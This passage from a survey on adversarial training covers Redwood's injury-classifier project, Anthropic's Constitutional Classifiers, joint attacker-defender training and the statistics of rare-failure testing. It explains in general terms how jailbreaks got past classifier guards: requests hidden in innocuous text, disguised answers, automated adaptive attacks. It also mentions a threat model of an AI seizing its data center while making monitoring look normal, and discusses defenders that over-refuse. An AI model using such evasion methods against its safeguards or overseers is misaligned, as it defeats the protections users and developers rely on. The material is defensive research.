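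The RoBERTa results show what caused the damage. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right, both averaged over the 12 outside datasets and on a separate set of questions that people wrote to fool RoBERTa.

| Training questions | Outside datasets | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| All adversarial attempts, sampled at random | 42.6% | 21.3% |
| Only attempts that fooled the model | 38.0% | 21.9% |
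| Original data | 46.6% | 15.7% |
| Original data and normal | 47.7% | 16.1% |
| Original data and random attempts | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| Original data and successful attempts | 42.2% | 25.2% |

Most of the loss came from keeping only the successful attempts. Compared with adding normal questions to the original data, adding a random sample of attempts gained 8.5 points on the adversarial test and lost an average of 0.7 points across 12 other datasets. That average slightly favors adversarial data because one of the 12 datasets, DROP, was also built adversarially. Without DROP, the loss is 1.3 points. For BERT, the corresponding loss over all 12 datasets is 1.8 points.

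Keeping only the questions that fool a model changes the mix of questions in the training data. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the normal questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Workers had a financial reason to avoid the kinds of question that BERT answered well, so training data built from their successes contained fewer of those questions.

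Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few to judge the method, so they ran 20. They used a two-class version of the Adversarial NLI task and only ten passages. One group of workers tried to fool a classifier that the researchers updated after every round, another tried to fool a fixed classifier, and a third worked without a classifier. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same passages, without trying to fool a model.

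For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It also beat the one trained on attacks against the fixed model, so updating the model helped. Its accuracy was 84.4%, well below the 93.2% of individual human labelers. A different network reached 85.8% when trained on the attacks against the updated model and 83.1% when trained on ordinary data.

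The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the answer in a passage | Choose one of two labels |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Examples kept | Successful attempts, or a random sample | All that passed the label check |
| Main test | Datasets from other sources | Expert sentences on the same passages |

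The studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Wallace and colleagues also tested their three classifiers on two outside datasets, where all three performed about as well as the classifier they had started from. Many rounds of retraining improved accuracy on the material the adversaries had worked on, including examples that were not attacks, but there was no sign that the gain carried over to other material.

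Nie and colleagues' results on specialized tests fit this reading. Adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and workers had often used numbers to fool the early models. Accuracy on misspelled text hardly changed. Many rounds are therefore most justified for a classifier with a narrow task and stable inputs. Developers who expect unfamiliar inputs should include them in the attacks, since the rounds are unlikely to cover them by accident.

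### Training the attacker and the defender together

Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacking and target models jointly but did not try it. Several projects did so in 2025 and 2026. Some train a guard, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or actions. Others train the language model itself to resist attacks, so their results are less directly relevant to classifiers.

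*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard that judges whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy. In each round, it generates requests from an archive of attack strategies, runs the agent's actions in isolated environments and discards cases that its verifier can't judge. It mixes the remaining cases with saved examples from earlier rounds and trains the guard on equal numbers of compliant and violating cases. It adds strategies that pass a test to the archive. A control run with a fixed archive separates the effect of new strategies from the effect of more training.

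An attacker that starts out too weak earns no reward and learns nothing. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore first trains its attacker on a collection of known attacks. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which defends models that read images and text, tested skipping the initial training for both the attacker and the defender. With the same total number of training steps, the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 9.3% on one benchmark and from 3.0% to 42.0% on another.

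Attacks can also lose variety, as Perez and colleagues saw. When *SecTOW* removed its check on the quality of attacks, the attacker earned high rewards with repetitive queries that did little to improve the defender. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), however, which trains groups of cooperating agents, the variety of attacks rose and fell during training but ended higher than it began. Attacks succeeded 12% less often against agents trained with these evolving attackers than against agents trained on a fixed pool. *CoER* (2026) keeps using earlier attackers in training so that its defender, also an agent, does not forget how to resist them.

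A defender can stop every attack by refusing every request, so its training has to discourage this. *MAGIC* uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) rewards its defender for helping with the harmless ones. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard and applies the same disguises to harmful and harmless requests, so the guard can't use an unusual form as a sign of harm and has to learn from the content.

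*CoER* penalizes refusal. Its defender earns 1 for completing the user's task while resisting the attack, $-0.2$ for resisting but failing the task, and $-1$ if the attack succeeds. If an agent that attempts the task either falls for the attack, with probability $p$, or completes the task, its expected reward is $1-2p$. Refusing, which earns $-0.2$, is therefore better only when $p$ is above 0.6.

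*FORK* (2026) tested every version of its attacker against every version of its guard, which also shows whether later guards still stop old attacks. Averaged over the attackers, the share of attacks that succeeded within five attempts fell from 51.0% with the initial guard to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. Two more updates brought no further improvement. Each newly trained attacker regained 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points against the guard it faced. The agent still completed 81.5% to 85.6% of harmless tasks with any of the guards, so they did not improve simply by blocking more. But these figures come from the 65 pairs of tasks used in training, so attacks could succeed more often on new tasks.

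## A project worked through: the injury classifier of 2022

Redwood Research is a nonprofit lab that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. It tried to take adversarial training further than the projects in the previous section, aiming for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never made one particular kind of mistake. The project, which Ziegler and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, fell well short of this. But they released their data and classifiers and described many of their own errors, so readers can see where the effort went and what it achieved.

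### A rule that people can judge

The system's generator, a language model, read three sentences of a story (the prompt) and wrote the next one (the completion). A classifier then scored the completion for signs that it introduced an injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the completion and the generator tried again, up to 100 times. The failure that mattered was a false negative, in which the classifier let through a completion that introduced an injury.

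There is little demand for a story generator that avoids injuries. Redwood chose the rule as a stand-in for something a powerful AI system must never do, and it kept two features of that problem. First, people can judge each case, but the effort limits how many they can judge. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people examining tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a deployed system might produce. Second, no simple program can decide whether a sentence implies an injury. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), the project's leader argued that researchers with an automatic checker would be tempted to use it far more often than they could ever consult people. Otherwise the team wanted the task to be easy, so that non-experts could recognize failures and a small model could do reasonably well.

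Under the labeling instructions, a completion was injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, but damage to robots and skeletons did not, and labelers had to ask whether vampires counted. The definition included even a passing hint that someone had died, which caused problems later.

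### The data and the three attacks

The prompts came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction. The team built the generator by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, on the same archive. They mistakenly used only the first stories in order of file name, so the generator learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that the test might therefore cover only a narrow range of injuries.

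Injuries are rare in random excerpts, so the team searched for promising ones with hand-written rules. The word "sliced" near a weapon and far from any food was a good sign, for example. More than 100 people labeled the results as injurious, harmless or unsure, and the team counted "unsure" as injurious in training to make the classifier cautious. The classifier itself was DeBERTa V3, a pretrained language model with 304 million parameters. After training a baseline version on these ordinary examples, the team attacked it in three ways:

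| Source of training examples | Number | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases of those attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites made with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote prompts and completions on a web page that showed the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a text if its score was below 0.05 and they believed it still described an injury.

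People write slowly, so in the second round the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful attacks. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, then had people label them. Only about a fifth were injurious. GPT-3 could easily drop the injury while changing the names and details, and the classifier was more likely to accept paraphrases without an injury.

The third round gave contractors an injurious text to start from and a tool for disguising it. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, as measured by the gradient. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor had to choose replacements that kept the injury. In one example that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a text about searching through a hundred bodies for a survivor started with a score of 0.67. Over 23 minutes, the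 attacker alternated between the tool's suggestions and manual edits, some of which pushed the score back up, and ended with a text that still included the bodies but scored 0.002.

The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, without much success. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text was injurious, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless text, and the attacks became repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues also objected more generally that a model that could identify injurious texts better than the classifier should replace it. Filan disputed this in the interview because people label whatever the attacker finds, which adds new information. Ziegler agreed that the objection was "a little bit overstated". An attacking model can point people to cases where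 the classifier is likely to be wrong, but if it starts with the same knowledge as the classifier, he would not expect it to produce failures reliably.

Contractors were allowed to write completions that the generator would probably never produce, because requiring realistic ones would have slowed them down. Another reason, according to Ziegler, was that a generator trying to get an injury past the filter would not stick to its usual output.

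### A cautious threshold at little cost

A classifier that rejects everything never misses an injury, so the team also needed to measure how much filtering reduced the quality of completions. They showed people pairs of completions for the same prompt, one from the filtered system and one from the generator alone, and asked which was better. The score was the filtered system's share of wins, with a tie counted as half a win, so 50% meant that filtering did not reduce quality. To avoid collecting new judgments for every threshold, they first collected judgments on pairs of unfiltered completions and used them to simulate the filter at many settings. They then chose the lowest threshold at which the score was above 48% with high confidence.

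The chosen thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. At these thresholds, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless completions and, in use, more than half of all the completions the generator proposed. Yet in a test on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered completions over unfiltered ones 49.2% to 49.6% of the time.

This was possible because a story can continue in many equally good ways. A generator that can't describe a sword stroke can describe the weather instead. Filan pointed out that a player trying to win at Go has far less freedom, and Ziegler agreed that so much caution would probably seriously hurt performance on such tasks. The project's most impressive result, a cautious threshold with little loss of quality, is therefore also the least likely to carry over to other tasks.

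### Results on ordinary stories

The team compared four versions of the classifier, each trained with data from one more attack than the last. It removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one it added, so all four versions had the same number of training examples. It tested them on 100,033 new completions that it had not selected for injuries. Two people labeled each completion, and a third settled disagreements. They labeled 2,447 completions (2.4%) as injurious.

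| Version | Injuries missed | Harmless completions rejected | Estimated failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| With manual attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-made attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

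Filtering reduced the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4% to roughly 0.003%, but the baseline classifier with its strict threshold had already achieved this reduction. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, for better or worse, even though it replaced 11% of the ordinary training data with very different text.

Between them, the four versions of the classifier missed only four different completions, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious, a remark implying that someone named Alex had died. In one of the debatable completions, a character tells another that he hadn't looked so good the last time they met, which could mean he had been hurt or drunk. The final version caught the remark about Alex but missed this one, which the other versions had caught. There were too few misses to rank the four classifiers.

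### Estimating the failure rate

The failure rates in the table account for the system's retries, so they are not simply the proportion of injurious completions among those the classifier accepted in testing. In the middle of a sword fight, most completions involve an injury. The generator may need 20 attempts before the classifier accepts one, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Such prompts contribute few accepted completions to the test data, but in use each produces one output, just as a calm prompt does.

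Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this with weights. For each prompt $x$, they generated 100 more completions and measured the share $\hat a(x)$ that the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is then

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{\hat a(x)}$$

where the sums run over the accepted test completions, and $c_i$ is 1 if people labeled completion $i$ injurious and 0 otherwise. An accepted completion from a prompt where the classifier accepts only one in 20 counts 20 times.

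An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 90% of prompts are calm, and that for these the classifier accepts 80% of completions and never misses an injury. The other 10% are fight scenes, where it accepts 5% of completions, and 0.1% of all completions are injuries that it wrongly accepts. Among accepted completions, the share of injuries is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.001}{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.05}\approx0.014\%$$

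The classifier accepts 5% of completions for fight-scene prompts, including the 0.1% that contain an injury it missed. In use, injuries therefore appear in 2% of the outputs for those prompts and 0.2% of all outputs. The unweighted proportion of injuries among accepted completions is too low by a factor of about 14. Counting each miss 20 times and each accepted calm completion 1.25 times gives the correct 0.2%.

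In the actual data, the correction was small. The weights add up to roughly the number of test completions, so an estimate of 0.003% means that the baseline's two misses had a combined weight of only about 3. But weights could be as high as 100, and a single miss of that weight would have raised the estimate more than 30-fold, to about 0.1%.

The intervals in the table come from bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the prompts. The lower bounds reach zero because a resample can easily leave out both misses, and the upper bounds are too low because a resample can't include a heavily weighted miss that was never in the data. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the true rate could be substantially higher than the estimate.

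The method let the team use one set of labels for all four classifiers, whereas labeling each system's actual outputs would have taken four sets. Ziegler told Filan that the method was also partly a fix, because the team had already paid for the labels when they realized that the simple proportion did not measure what they cared about.

### Results under attack

The second test measured how long contractors needed to find an injurious text that the classifier accepted. They attacked each classifier at its strict threshold, without knowing which version they faced, and other people checked the results. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the rewriting tool. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% intervals:

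| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases, but a contractor with the tool could still expect about nine successes in four hours.

The tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which the team later described as a factor of two. The team's earlier figure of a tenfold gain was only a rough impression. The researchers believe the tool helps more with finding blatant failures than with the weak ones contractors usually found, but they did not measure this.

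The team also calculated that finding one miss in the baseline's ordinary output would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could produce one in 13 minutes for about $8. Most of that difference comes from searching deliberately rather than from the tool, since contractors without it needed only 20 minutes. Neither figure can replace the other, because an attack that takes 13 minutes to find may involve a text that no ordinary user would write.

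Later versions of the classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final version worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so retraining had apparently added few new weaknesses but left some old ones unfixed.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each version, without knowing which attacks went with which version, and the ratings were somewhat lower for the later versions. In the worst attack on the baseline, a character lost their only hand, while the worst on the final version merely implied, in a scene set in the afterlife, that a character's father had died. But ten examples per version and a single rater are weak evidence, and contractors had little reason to look for severe injuries.

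### The team's reassessment

Researchers on the team soon found much worse failures than the contractors had. The paper includes one that took about an hour to find, in which a character's heart explodes. In a follow-up after publication, a team member wrote another in about 40 minutes. In it, two people talk quietly in a garden, then a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the sentence ends with a list of patrol vehicles and watercraft. The classifier scored this 0.10%, low enough to pass.

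When a reader tried the passage on GPT-3, the model missed the death if asked directly but identified it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the attacker had tuned the passage to fool their classifier. The relevant question would be how quickly someone could fool GPT-3 with the same tool.

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview, and the team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. The team suggested several reasons for the weak result but described most of them as informed speculation.

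Data did support one reason, that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With a threshold of 0.5, at which it picks the more likely class, it marked more than 99% of the held-out tool-made rewrites as harmless, although about two thirds were injurious. It caught such texts only because the real threshold was so low. Group DRO had the opposite problem, because networks fit every training example and the weights stopped mattering. Extra weight might have been expected to help here, but the team had tried including the adversarial examples three to five times as often and saw almost no effect. They blamed the model's small size and the small number of examples.

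The examples were also mostly borderline. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely detectable. In a typical example, the completion hints that someone's throat had been cut the day before. A classifier trained mainly on such hints may learn little about injuries stated outright, such as exploding hearts. A miscommunication added to the problem by removing the "unsure" option when the test set was labeled, so people had to call many doubtful texts injurious.

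The team also retrained too rarely. They updated the target only once while collecting the tool-made attacks, so contractors who found a trick that worked could keep repeating it. Until the final test, an attack counted as a success if it scored below 0.05, about 25 times the finished filter's threshold, so some of the training attacks would not have passed that filter.

The most worrying explanation for the doubled attack times is that the classifier may have learned to suspect text with traces of the tool, such as odd word choices and rambling endings, without getting any better at recognizing injuries. That would explain why contractors using familiar methods took longer while a researcher with different habits could still produce a blatant failure within the hour. Attack times also doubled without the tool, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the same contractors may have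 kept the same habits, and the training data also included handwritten attacks. More rounds would have tested this explanation, since attackers would have needed ordinary-looking text to succeed.

Poor choices in training could explain much of the results, so the team did not consider the project good evidence that adversarial training fails. It concluded only that this kind of robustness is not easy to achieve.

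### Choosing a better task

To address these problems, the team wanted to reward contractors for blatant failures, improve the tools, and retrain after many small batches. It also wanted to change the task. Ziegler told Filan that he would now define the catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier on a wider definition, to leave a margin of safety between the two. The project had used the wide definition for both training and testing, so missing a case on which reasonable readers could disagree counted as a failure.

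The team also wanted a task in which only a capable model could fail. The injury classifier mostly failed because it didn't understand the text, and a larger model would probably fix many of those failures without teaching anyone much about alignment. Redwood is concerned with failures that take skill and can hardly happen by accident, such as an AI system taking over the data center it runs in while making the monitoring look normal. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator to avoid them. A weak model would then rarely fail, and a model that described injuries vividly would have to know enough about them to learn to avoid them.

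There is also a case for using a task where false alarms are a serious problem. On the story task, an extremely low threshold removed nearly all the ordinary failures before adversarial training began, which left almost nothing for that training to improve. A task that ruled out such a low threshold would make differences between training methods easier to detect. It might not have changed the result here, however, because the four versions performed about equally well on ordinary stories even at higher thresholds.

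Redwood next moved to much simpler tasks, where a short program can check for the forbidden behavior, so it could compare attacks and training methods quickly. By the time of the interview, colleagues who study the internal workings of networks had used their findings from some of the small models trained on these tasks to design attacks. Ziegler called the results very preliminary.

The 20 rounds that Wallace and colleagues ran, described in the previous section, support the advice to retrain more often. But in FORK, also described there, the benefit stopped after two updates.

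## Failure-driven training of classifiers that guard language models

Developers of widely used language models now run classifiers much like Redwood's filter to check what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. Attackers write jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Unlike in Redwood's story task, a false alarm here blocks a real user, and the developer also pays to run the classifier on every message.

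*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed, meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team had first tried to train harmful behavior out of language models using successful attacks. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code, so they turned to separate classifiers.

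### From written rules to training data

The developers start with a constitution, which lists in plain language what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed list supplies harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages lacked such examples.

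A language model with no training to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known attacks and ask it to invent new ones. Weak attacks can make the classifier worse, so Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model. Finally, the developers add harmless examples to limit false alarms.

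The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's input. The other read the model's output as it appeared and, after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimated the probability that the full response would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the response off. It couldn't take that decision back, so what mattered in use was the highest estimate so far. Training moved gradually toward that quantity:

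$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\,\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_t$ is the classifier's score at token $t$, $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects each update.

### Two systems behind the 2025 figures

The paper reports over 3,000 hours of attacks and modest running costs, but for different systems. The attackers faced a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got adequate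 answers to all ten questions. Many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover many of its points.

The prototype also had a programming error outside the classifiers that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response. Because of this error, one attack at first looked like a complete success.

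A later version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. The guarded model refused more than 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. This version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider range of topics, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

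Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours in one week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### What counts as universal

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them.

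They illustrate this with a simple model. An attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step given a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance given one with half the detail. If the attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest, roughly what the best participant achieved, the average chance of completing a step is $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$. The chance of completing all 20 steps of a process is then about 0.5%, compared with 36% using an unguarded language model. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores the chance to ask again after a failure, so it probably exaggerates the protection.

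In the tests, "no universal jailbreak" meant only that no single submitted attack got answers to every question on the list with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. An attack that worked on seven of eight questions would not count as universal. For the 2026 tests, Anthropic therefore also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that worked on at least six of the eight.

### The 2026 redesign

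Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through innocuous material, so the input classifier didn't recognize it. Others made the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier missed because it checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed both weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which checks the response together with the request. This makes it harder for an attack to hide the meaning of either one.

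The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, so the next version used a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the main one. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can flag exchanges much more readily than one that refuses requests outright. Because it ran on every exchange, it still accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute.

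Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe scores the text for harm by taking a weighted sum of these activations, so it needs almost no computation of its own. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

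Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange while the probe scores every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin identically, and an ordinary loss would push the score for that shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The formula resembles the KL adversary's weights, with the harm score in place of the loss. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless. A high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which discourages false alarms.

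In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the decision used a weighted average of their two scores. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone. The table compares the four designs, with the old pair's computing cost set at 100:

| Design | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
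|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, Claude Opus 4. Participants attacked the final system for over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

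The savings in compute are much better established than the gains in robustness. At the old pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only two could easily be luck. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Most of the drop in refusals, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, can't be due to the new design, because Anthropic's updated version of the old pair refused only 0.073%.

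The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also covered only people in the paid program. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with a small classifier, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### What retraining could and couldn't fix

If a disguised answer reads exactly like a harmless one, an output classifier has to give both the same score, however many examples it is retrained on. The exchange classifier was the old input classifier with more text to read, and it needed no special training, which suggests that the old system had lacked context more than examples. The bug that released 128 extra tokens needed a software repair, and the cascade and the probe reduced the compute the system needed.

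Retraining works better when the classifier's input already contains the information it needs. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong skills in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests in these areas and route them to a weaker model. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to the reported technique, and the new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests.

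False alarms can also prompt retraining. Fable 5's original biology classifier blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, this sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not report its false negative rate.

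Some requests remain ambiguous even to a classifier that sees the whole exchange. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same thing, differing only in who they are and what permission they have. Anthropic blocks such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can verify. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's statement at Fable 5's launch that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. Up to 5% of sessions therefore did, which burdens users far more than refusing 0.05% of queries, even allowing for the different units. Switching to a weaker model is still less of a burden on the user than an outright refusal.

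### Other guards

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage only checks whether a message is about a certain topic, such as biology, whereas Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to look for jailbreak attempts. Topic is easier to detect, but a topic filter must also send every harmless biology question to the next stage.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an open-source guard. They gave a language model a few labeled examples in its instructions instead of training it. This guard outperformed ShieldGemma, an openly available guard model, on two datasets and against three kinds of attack. But in a comparison by Sharma and colleagues, trained classifiers beat a model with 32 examples in its instructions. A guard's training data may therefore matter more than whether it was trained.

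### How the guards held up in 2026

The most damaging evidence came from automated attacks that adapt to the guard. In February 2026, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also defeated an input classifier at OpenAI. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The attack evaded the deployed exchange classifier 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their performance.

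That result makes an earlier finding by Cunningham and colleagues less reassuring. Two attacks on the 2025 design had cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, so an attacker who got past the guard received worse help. The researchers had warned that better attacks might avoid this loss of accuracy.

Fable 5's guards did better in tests around its launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public program produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. In Anthropic's automated tests of simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

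Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared four developers' models in July. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
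|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

These tests covered each model with all its safeguards, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. They also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, the kind that defeated Constitutional Classifiers in February.

AISI's testers have found a way past every system they have examined, but Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across model generations. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

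## Measuring failures that are rare

If a classifier fails once in 100,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 will probably contain no failures, yet a billion uses will produce about 10,000. To measure a rate this low, developers can test far more inputs or choose the test inputs so that fewer are enough. Either approach tells them little about whether an attacker would succeed, so they need different measures for that.

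### The rule of three

Suppose that a classifier fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-np}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By this rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 labeled trials without a single failure. Any failure raises the requirement:

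| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 300,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 474,000 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 630,000 |

A classifier's true failure rate must be far below the target for it to pass such a test reliably. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the classifier has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 2.8 million.

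The amount of testing needed grows quickly as failures become more serious. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a hypothetical carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to show that the car is worth deploying.

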